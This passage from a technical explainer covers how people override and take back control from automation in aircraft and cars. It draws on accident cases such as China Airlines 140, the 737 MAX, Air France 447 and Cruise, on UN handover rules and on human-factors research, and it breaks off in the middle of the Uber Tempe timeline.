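### Emergency stops

Factory machines have a simpler override, the red emergency-stop button. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

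- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a fault could restart a machine that still has power. A companion standard, ISO 13850, gives the emergency stop priority over every other function in every mode. The button must latch when pressed, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

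The choice between the two categories depends on what the machine does when its power is cut. A light conveyor belt stops almost at once, so category 0 is suitable. A heavy lathe spindle may coast for a long time, so braking it with the motor is safer. A crane that holds scrap metal with an electromagnet would drop its load if the magnet lost power, so the stop has to leave the magnet on.

Most factory machines are safe when stationary and without power, but an aircraft in flight has no such state. US Airways 1549 was in the Hudson within about three and a half minutes of losing thrust, and cutting power to the computers of a fly-by-wire aircraft would take away most of the pilots' control. A car can stop, but cutting the power is a poor way to stop it. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that stops steering leaves its lane after about 40 m, little more than a second at 130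 km/h, and then coasts through traffic. The override in such a vehicle therefore has to give control to a person or begin a controlled stop, which is closer to category 1.

### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, attributes the slip partly to the layout, because the lever is below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the pilot's hand does when reducing power.

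The crew tried to continue the landing.

| Seconds after the slip | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into go-around mode |
| 13–31 | First officer pushes the control wheel forward; stabilizer moves from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots; stabilizer stays at 12.3° |
| 52 | Automatic stall protection increases thrust |
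| 58 | Captain takes over |
| 66 | Captain abandons the landing and adds power; aircraft climbs steeply |
| 100 | Aircraft hits the ground |

The nose rose to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

The A300 has two sets of surfaces for controlling pitch. The horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, tilts slowly to keep the aircraft balanced, or "in trim". The elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge that respond to the pilot's control wheel. The stabilizer is much more powerful than the elevators and has about three times their area.

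Pushing the wheel overrode the autopilot at the elevators only. The autopilot still controlled the stabilizer and tilted it nose-up to counteract the push. At first the two roughly cancelled out and the aircraft came back down towards its glide path, so the override appeared to be working, but the elevators were running out of travel. Disconnecting the autopilots stopped them from moving the stabilizer further but did not return it to its earlier position. The engines hang below the wings, so when they then produced more thrust, they pushed the nose up further than the elevators could correct.

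A push of more than 15 kg on the wheel disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force disconnected it in landing and go-around modes. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the designers assumed that crews would not push against the autopilot for long. The manual warned of the danger but also described the override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally. The commission found this confusing because the manual gave pilots no way to tell when an override was appropriate. A pilot who suspected a fault would have had to diagnose it before deciding whether to override.

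The crew had few clues to the stabilizer's position. The first officer pressed the trim switches on his control wheel, but they were inactive with the autopilot engaged. The trim indicators were outside the pilots' normal view in a dark cockpit. During development, the A300-600 had sounded a warning whenever the stabilizer moved, including in automatic flight. The British aviation authority asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound whenever the autopilot was in command.

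The crew also made mistakes. They engaged the autopilots in the wrong mode, failed to change it and continued an approach that was no longer working. They could have disconnected the autopilots and trimmed the aircraft much earlier. But crews had pushed against the autopilot in similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, so the designer had good reason to expect it to happen again. In the 1991 incident, near Moscow, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled repeatedly before the crew recovered.

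Airbus had responded in June 1993 with a software change that let a 15 kg push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None needed repair before the accident, so the airline had not installed the change. The commission concluded that it would have prevented the out-of-trim condition. French and American authorities made the change compulsory after the accident.

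NTSB (1994) recommended that the A300 and A310 autopilots disconnect in several ways, in any mode and at any height, as Boeing and Douglas autopilots did. Airbus defended the 400-foot limit by arguing that pilots needed only slight inputs so close to landing. The board objected that the stabilizer could still reach its limit before touchdown.

### The 737 MAX and MCAS

The Boeing safeguards the NTSB listed in 1994 included a switch that stops the electric trim when the pilot moves the control column in the opposite direction. Boeing bypassed that switch for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle acceptably near a stall by tilting the stabilizer nose-down, so it had to keep working while a pilot pulled back on the column.

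The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Each activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, it started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

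In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard. It assumed that they would recognise the unwanted movement and start to respond within about four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees. The US House Transportation Committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had needed more than ten seconds, which is long enough for a complete activation, and had judged the result catastrophic.

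The simulator tests behind the assessment were also too easy. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real fault, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall and the speed and altitude readings conflicted, so the pilots had to find one problem among several alarms. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the FAA's guidance permitted such assumptions and gave no clear direction on multiple alerts.

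The crew could stop MCAS completely with two cutout switches between the seats. On the previous 737, one of these switches disabled only the autopilot's trim, so the pilots kept their electric trim. On the MAX, either switch disabled both. A crew that shut off MCAS therefore lost the easiest way to reverse the trim changes MCAS had made, and had to turn a wheel by hand.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim after the second MCAS activation. The first officer then tried the manual trim wheel and reported that it was not working. The aircraft was flying beyond its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, with the engines still at take-off power. Aerodynamic load rises with the square of speed, so at 340 knots it is about 85% greater than at 250. The pilots were also holding the nose up with the elevators, which put more load on the screw that moves the stabilizer.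 Manuals for early 737s described a way to relieve that load by briefly letting the nose drop, but the aircraft loses height in the process. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on and made two short corrections. MCAS pushed the nose down a final time five seconds later.

The override did work for another crew. The day before the Lion Air accident, pilots flying the same aircraft with the same fault used the cutout switches and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. They acted while they could still turn the wheel by hand. The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators later disagreed about how much weight to give the Flight 302 crew's handling of speed and thrust. Either way, the override worked for only one of three crews, so it was not a reliable safeguard.

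The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS activates only once for each genuine rise in angle of attack.
- It cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots are unable to control pitch with the column alone.

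Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. That is enough here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The third change matters most for the override because it works even if the first two fail. Boeing also provided simulator training, and the revised checklist allows both pilots to turn the trim wheel together. The cutout switches still disable all electric trim.

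### Shared control as an alternative to a switch

In both aircraft, person and machine acted on pitch at the same time through different surfaces, and the machine's part was hard to perceive. Haptic shared control makes them act on one control, so that the person feels any disagreement as a force. A common design for steering uses a motor that turns the wheel towards the machine's target:

motor torque = K × (machine's target angle − actual wheel angle)

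The gain K sets the machine's authority. A driver's arms behave somewhat like a spring as well, with a stiffness H that increases when they tighten their grip. If we ignore the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

wheel angle = (K × machine's target + H × driver's target) / (K + H)

At that point, the torque between them is KH/(K + H) times the difference between the two targets. Suppose the machine wants to go straight on and the driver wants 10 degrees of left steering to avoid debris. With an illustrative grip stiffness of 0.6 N·m per degree, the result depends on K:

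| K (N·m per degree) | Machine's share of authority | Resulting wheel angle | Torque needed for the full 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 7.5° | 2 N·m |
| 0.6 | 50% | 5.0° | 6 N·m |
| 1.8 | 75% | 2.5° | 18 N·m |

The driver can always get the full angle by pushing harder, so the override needs no button or change of mode. The gain must be low enough for an ordinary driver to do this. UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment limits the force needed to override lane-keeping assistance to 50 N. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that force produces a torque of 9.5 N·m, which rules out the highest gain in the table for this manoeuvre.

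One weakness of this design is that if the driver lets go, H in the equation falls to zero and the wheel goes to the machine's target, even if the machine is following the old lane markings at a set of roadworks. Another is that a person may feel a force without knowing its cause. The pilots at Nagoya felt strong resistance on the control wheel and did not realise that the autopilot had caused it.

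### The Delft debate

De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology debate this form of shared control. They start from six problems with automation: loss of awareness, loss of skill, uneven workload, changes in behaviour, overreliance and failure to use the system at all. Abbink argues that haptic shared control is the remedy, because a driver who never stops steering remains involved and can catch errors when the automation suddenly reaches its limits. The opposing side argues that traded control offers the best prospect of improving road safety, and that shared control may have some of the same problems.

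Simulator experiments give each side some support. Griffiths and Gillespie reported in 2005 that guidance through the steering wheel improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced drivers' need to look at the road by 29%. In a 2012 experiment with 42 drivers, Mulder, Abbink and Boer found that shared control reduced the largest lane-keeping errors on bends by 11% compared with manual driving, with less steering activity. Full automation reduced those errors by 35%.

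De Winter and Dodou had already criticised the benefits of shared control over manual driving as meagre in 2011. Abbink replies that better performance was never the aim. He argues that the important comparison is what happens when the automation fails. In a relevant 2015 experiment, all three debaters (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter) had 32 people drive with no guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two versions that acted only when the car strayed from the lane centre. Near the end of each drive, they switched the guidance off without warning.

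All four kinds of guidance prevented large errors. Continuous guidance gave the most accurate steering, but drivers steered worse for a short time after it disappeared. Guidance that acted only outside the set band had no such after-effect. Drivers had evidently come to rely on the continuous torque even though their hands never left the wheel. The effect was brief, so it qualifies Abbink's argument but hardly refutes it.

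Evidence from real roads supports automatic emergency braking, one kind of traded control. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found in 2017 that cars with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking struck the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them. But emergency braking acts for a second or two and leaves the driver in charge the rest of the time, so we can infer little from its success about a system that steers for an hour and then needs help.

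De Winter and colleagues identify two experiments, from 2010 and 2021, that compare traded and shared control side by side, while a review they cite found 189 studies on takeover warnings alone. Their proposed compromise between the two kinds of control is therefore still a hypothesis for designers to test. Under it, the motorway car would drive itself on the open road and guide the driver's hands through the roadworks. Regulation 157 already permits something similar for a few seconds while the car gradually reduces its steering support.

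### Tests for an assessor

The A300's override worked as a pilot would expect in most modes but failed in two, so an assessor has to repeat the relevant tests in every mode. The figures below are suggestions for the motorway car.

| Test | Procedure | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Seat the shortest and tallest intended drivers as they would sit to watch a film, in the dark | Anyone has to lean forward or search for the control |
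| First reaction | Create a hazard without telling drivers how to override, and record what they do first | A common first reaction, such as braking, has no effect |
| Timing | Measure from the driver's first input to the change in speed or direction, then add a slow driver's takeover time | The total exceeds the time budget for a hazard that relies on the driver |
| Strength | Override at maximum speed and from the worst position the system can create | The weakest intended user cannot do it with the controls that remain |
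| Single faults | Disable each sensor, computer and power supply in turn | One fault both creates the need for the override and disables it |
| Realistic alarms | Inject the original fault, with every warning it produces | Drivers respond later than the safety case assumes |
| Prolonged opposition | Steer or brake against the system for 60 seconds while recording every actuator | Any actuator builds up a force against the driver |
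| Release | Let go after a successful override | The system repeats the rejected action without a new reason |
| Accidental input | Press the controls with knees, bags and the arm of a slumped dummy | The system switches off with nobody steering |
| False obstacle | Simulate a lorry alongside while the driver swerves | The car blocks the swerve for longer than the safety case allows |
| State left behind | Switch off on a bend, in crosswind and during braking, then ask the driver what is still active | The car veers sharply, or the driver gives the wrong answer |

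## Handing control back, and stopping safely when nobody takes it

Unlike an override, which the driver starts, a handover is started by the system, which has to keep driving until someone takes the wheel. UN Regulation 157 prescribes the handover in detail, including what the car must do if nobody responds.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations text leads to five steps:

1. **Request.** The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event or a failure, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem.
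2. **Continued driving.** The car keeps steering and controlling its speed. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road.
3. **Escalation.** Within four seconds of the request, the car must intensify the warning and add a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel. The stronger warning lasts until the request ends.
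4. **Minimal risk manoeuvre.** If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins to stop by itself, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², apart from brief jolts to rouse the driver.
5. **Standstill.** The system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the next time the engine starts.

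The driver can take over at any point, including during the minimal risk manoeuvre.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately and the braking may be harder. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures allow this. The loss of one sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe. A system that has failed severely may no longer be able to meet the regulation, and it need only "aim" at a safe handover.

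In the earlier illustrative distribution, 99% of drivers responded within about ten seconds. The regulation requires the system to wait at least ten seconds before starting the fallback, but sets no maximum. For an unplanned event, the designer has to use the distance left to work out the latest time the fallback can safely start.

### How early the request must come

For a planned event, the shortest distance that allows the full sequence is the distance the car covers in ten seconds plus its braking distance:

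d = 10v + v²/(2 × 4)

| Speed | Ten seconds of driving | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the car has to issue the takeover request at least 524 m before the point by which it must stop, and it takes about 19 seconds to go from the request to a standstill. That distance is three and a half times the detection range the regulation requires at this speed. The car therefore has to locate the exit from a map, and any error in the map or in the car's position adds to the 524 m.

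The calculation assumes that the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds. If it slows at 1 m/s² during that time, it is down to 94 km/h when the manoeuvre starts, and the total falls to 396 m. But the traffic behind then has to slow down for every request, including the many that the driver would have answered within three seconds. If the car holds its speed and then brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4, the total rises to 687 m.

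Reaching the hard shoulder can take longer than stopping in the lane, because the car normally may not begin a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre and may have to wait for a gap. Staying in a live lane is usually worse than taking a little more risk during the change, so the regulation allows the car to use a smaller gap than usual. An approaching driver may have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s² instead of 3. For example, a car that has slowed to 40 km/h and allows for an unseen vehicle coming along the shoulder at 80 km/h needs about 27 m clear behind it, compared with 36 m under the limits for an ordinary lane change.

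In the earlier roadworks example, a car that detects the warning sign 1 km ahead can wait up to 23 seconds after the takeover request before starting the manoeuvre. A car that first detects the barrier at 150 m is too close to wait and must brake immediately, while the request is still sounding. The ten-second rule keeps the fallback from starting too soon, but it does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before the car reaches the hazard.

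### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 handed over with no warning and no period of continued operation. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. These are the main events in the French investigators' reconstruction:

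| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Ice crystals have blocked the airspeed probes and the readings disagree; autopilot disconnects, and automatic thrust follows |
| First 15 s | Pilot flying corrects a roll and pulls the nose up; stall warning sounds briefly |
| 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins; pilot adds thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 1 min | Aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet, then falls |
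| About 1½ min | Captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the ocean, still stalled |

The airspeed fault also switched the flight computers to alternate law, so the crew lost the autopilot and the stall protection at the same moment.

The displays showed the effects of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but there was no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. Later, the stall warning made the situation harder to understand, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

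The crew had more time than the driver in the Xiaomi crash. The aircraft was flying level at a safe speed when the autopilot disconnected, and the crew could have kept it that way by holding the usual pitch and thrust. The first speed display recovered after 29 seconds and the others within about a minute. French investigators examined other flights on which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control. Crews can therefore survive an abrupt handover, but that depends on recognising the problem immediately and knowing how to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which this crew had not trained for.

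A more gradual design might have held the last pitch and thrust for a minute while the crew worked out what had happened. An autopilot can do that without an airspeed reading, at least in level flight. But in turbulence or a climb, the old settings might soon be wrong, and Qantas 72 shows the danger of letting computers fly on unreliable data. The extra minute also might not have saved Flight 447, since its pilots still had not identified the stall after four minutes.

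### The 2026 rules

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving, including cars with no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come as two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation (GTR). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while a GTR is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, whose members each decide whether to put it into law.

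Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect on adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an expected date of about a month after the vote. The GTR has no set date for taking effect. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

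*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the main change for handovers, which is a distinction between two types of feature. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a "fallback user", a person who must resume control on request, while an ADSF-2 feature does not. An ADSF-1 system must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If there is nobody to take over, or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the new name for the minimal risk condition.

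The same standard for the stop itself applies to both types. In April 2026, SAE corrected draft guidance that had implied a lower standard for ADSF-2. Under the revision, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both types aim to stop in a safe, legal place after leaving the ODD.

The new rules rely less on fixed numbers. Japan's delegate, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), told the World Forum that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on pass/fail tests. That makes sense for rules that cover both a private car on a motorway and a bus without a driver, since ten seconds' notice is useless when there is no driver to take over. It also gives the assessor more work, because the manufacturer now has to show why its chosen handover time is long enough.

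Some of the missing detail may matter. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They would require the car to:

- stop by itself if the person is not "suitably engaged" when the available time runs out;
- escalate its warnings if the person is slow to re-engage;
- suspend films and other activities that the car provides as soon as the handover starts;
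- reduce its own control gradually as the person takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle's response becomes unsafe;
- skip the handover and stop by itself if there is too little time for one.

Regulation 157 already requires escalation and blank screens, so the proposals suggest the broader text left out protections motorway drivers have now. The fourth proposal goes further than Regulation 157, under which the automated system switches off once an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel during a request to take over. It would help a driver who grabs the wheel and oversteers, but it would also add to the situations in which the computer could resist a driver who is steering sharply for a good reason.

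The older regulation will probably remain in use, since GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists it among the regulations that a UN task force wants to adapt to the new systems.

China has its own compulsory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026. In January 2026, the Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. A handover designed to the UN text may therefore not pass in China.

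### The Cruise crash of October 2023

All these rules treat stopping as the safe outcome, but a manoeuvre that is safe in one situation can injure someone in another. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching nearly 8 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

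The car's software had registered a collision but wrongly classed it as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, but this car had run someone over and should have stayed where it was. A human driver who had just seen a person fall in front of the car would probably have got out to look.

The following month, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay stopped after certain collisions. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal a fault this rare, and an assessor is more likely to find it by asking under what conditions pulling over is safe.

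Each fallback therefore needs its own operating envelope, as the normal driving function does:

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | Fast traffic, tunnels, railway crossings |
| Pull over | Steering, side and rear sensors, a clear space | After a collision, if someone may be under or beside the car |
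| Stay where it is | A parking brake | On railway tracks, beside a fire, in the way of an ambulance |

The envelope also has to account for faults in the car. A car on a motorway that hands back control because its rear radar has failed cannot safely cross two lanes to the hard shoulder, although it could have before the failure. The designer has to check each fallback against each fault and make sure that every fault leaves at least one fallback working.

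Regulation 157 permits a lane change during a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the change can be considered to minimise risk, given the traffic, the weather and any failures. The newer rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how, or what the end state should be, according to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the car should end up stationary with the parking brake on.

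A car can meet that expectation and still stop in an unsafe place. According to an SAE paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but this duty does not cover a car that reaches one in an "unsafe location", a term the regulation does not define. A collision on the way might come under another reporting rule, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction and blocks a fire engine might not appear in the reported figures.

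### The San Francisco power cut and remote help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff of what they detect. The power cut produced so many requests at once that replies came late, and the cars waited for them in the road. Waymo also said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. This shows that the cars could often manage without help, but their failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how many got stuck.

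People often imagine remote staff driving the car with a joystick. A UK paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four activities that the phrase "remote support" can cover:

| Activity | What the remote person does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated driving until someone lifts the block |
| Fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them |
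| Remote assistance | Supplies information while the car continues to drive itself |
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task |

Waymo's staff mostly provide remote assistance. They can confirm that a traffic light is out or suggest a way round a parked lorry, but the car's software remains responsible for steering, braking and avoiding other people. The staff cannot see what the cameras miss, lift a person from under a wheel or repair a sensor.

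Remote operators cannot help with an urgent hazard either. They have to look at the scene and understand it, just like a driver looking up from a film, and the network adds its own delay. At 130 km/h, a car travels 11 m during a 0.3-second delay, before the operator has begun to react. Remote driving also depends on the mobile network, which a power cut can take down when the cars most need it.

For slow problems, such as a blocked street, remote assistance works well as long as cars need it at different times. In an illustrative fleet of 800 cars, ten remote staff who each need 30 seconds per request can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours, so the staff receive 400 an hour, a third of what they can handle.

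Suppose that in a power cut every moving car needs help once every 15 minutes. Cars that are already waiting send no new requests, so the number of moving cars settles at 300, which together send 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the staff can handle. The other 500 cars are stopped in the road, and each request takes about 25 minutes to clear.

Keeping the whole fleet moving would take nearly three times as many staff, and on most days they would have little to do. Halving how often each car needs help would double the number of moving cars to 600 without extra staff. Waymo chose to reduce the need for help, announcing a software update that would tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should help with the next power cut, but an earthquake or a software fault could still leave hundreds of cars needing help.

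The designer therefore has to specify what a car does when it requests help and none comes. The UK paper suggests that future UN rules might cover this, and a European Commission paper from the same month proposes that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. A maximum wait is an obvious starting point. After a minute without a reply, a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out could proceed as at a four-way stop if its sensors are working, or move to the kerb if they are not. It could also avoid the affected area before it needs help.

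### Automatic emergency landing

An aircraft cannot pull over, so a fallback that needs no pilot has to finish the flight. Garmin, an American avionics company, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft whose only pilot falls ill. The US Federal Aviation Administration first certified it in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It then works through the rest of the flight:

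1. It chooses an airport, taking into account distance, fuel, runway length, terrain and weather.
2. It warns air traffic control with an automatic radio message and an emergency transponder code.
3. It flies the approach and lands.
4. It brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

A pilot who recovers can cancel the sequence by disconnecting the autopilot.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. According to the aircraft's operator, the pilots were able to fly but left the system on because the situation was complex. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt. Early news reports, based on the system's radio message,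 said that the pilot was incapacitated.

Autoland avoids the weakness that Air France 447 exposed, because it does not depend on someone suddenly understanding the situation. Its designers could limit the problem because the airports are in a database, terrain does not move, and controllers can clear other aircraft out of the way. The problem is harder to limit for a car stopping on a motorway, because the hard shoulder may be full of debris or not exist, and nobody clears the traffic.

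The system still has its own operating envelope. It needs satellite navigation, engine power, working flight controls and a long enough runway within range, so it would not have helped US Airways 1549. It also cannot detect a vehicle that has strayed onto the runway. The Colorado landing shows that the whole sequence can work in a real emergency, but it is only one case, and the two pilots on board were conscious and could have intervened. It does not show how well the system performs when nobody on board can fly.

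## Keeping the person ready to intervene

Few automated systems have a fallback as complete as Autoland, so most still depend on a person who is awake, watching and able to take control. People become less ready to do this the longer the automation works well. Their attention drifts, they stop checking a system that rarely fails, and they forget skills they no longer practise.

### Attention during monitoring

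In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by British wartime radar operators, who tended to miss submarines late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. About 12 times every half-hour it took a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. The half-hour limit in Bainbridge's argument comes from work of this kind.

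In psychology, "vigilance" means prolonged watching for rare events. Mackworth's percentages do not apply to driving. A motorway is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, but a driver using a good lane-keeping system may wait hours for something to correct, while Mackworth's volunteers waited an average of two and a half minutes for a signal.

A competing task makes people even less ready to intervene. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. On one drive, participants had to read words on signs above the road, which kept their eyes up. On the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the screen task, they took longer to regain control, left their lane more often, and had more erratic eye movements after the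 failure.

### Trust in reliable automation

People also check a system less as they come to trust it, which researchers call complacency. In the best-known experiment, published by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, participants at a simplified flight simulator had to keep a cursor on a target, manage fuel, and watch an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults, all at the same time. When the system missed a fault, they had to correct it themselves.

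Participants used the automation over four half-hour sessions. For some, its reliability stayed constant, and it corrected either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with variable automation caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those with constant automation caught 33%. In a second experiment, people who had only the engine gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults the automation missed.

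The 33% figure combines people whose automation was fairly good with people whose automation missed almost half the faults, so predictability may have mattered more than high reliability. These people also may not have been complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that someone with several tasks has to look away from each one some of the time, and that it is sensible to look least at whatever seldom needs attention. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that people look less often.

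If Moray is right, telling people to pay more attention won't help much, since they are already dividing their attention reasonably. The designer would have to take away one of the other tasks.

A similar change occurs over weeks on real roads. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Ian Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Those who had Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The group was small, but the change was in the same direction as in the laboratory results.

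### Loss of skill

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested how well airline pilots keep their skills. They had 16 pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation. They graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Performance on these tasks was linked to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

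Refresher training in which pilots only hand-fly a few approaches practises the skill that lasts best, so it should also cover the one that fades sooner. Sixteen pilots are too few to estimate how fast either skill fades, but the result is consistent with the Air France 447 accident, in which the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

For drivers who use lane keeping, the skill most at risk is probably judging whether a gap is closing too fast at motorway speed, because driving on other roads gives little practice at it.

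### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
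|---|---|
| About 6 | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Class changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around her |
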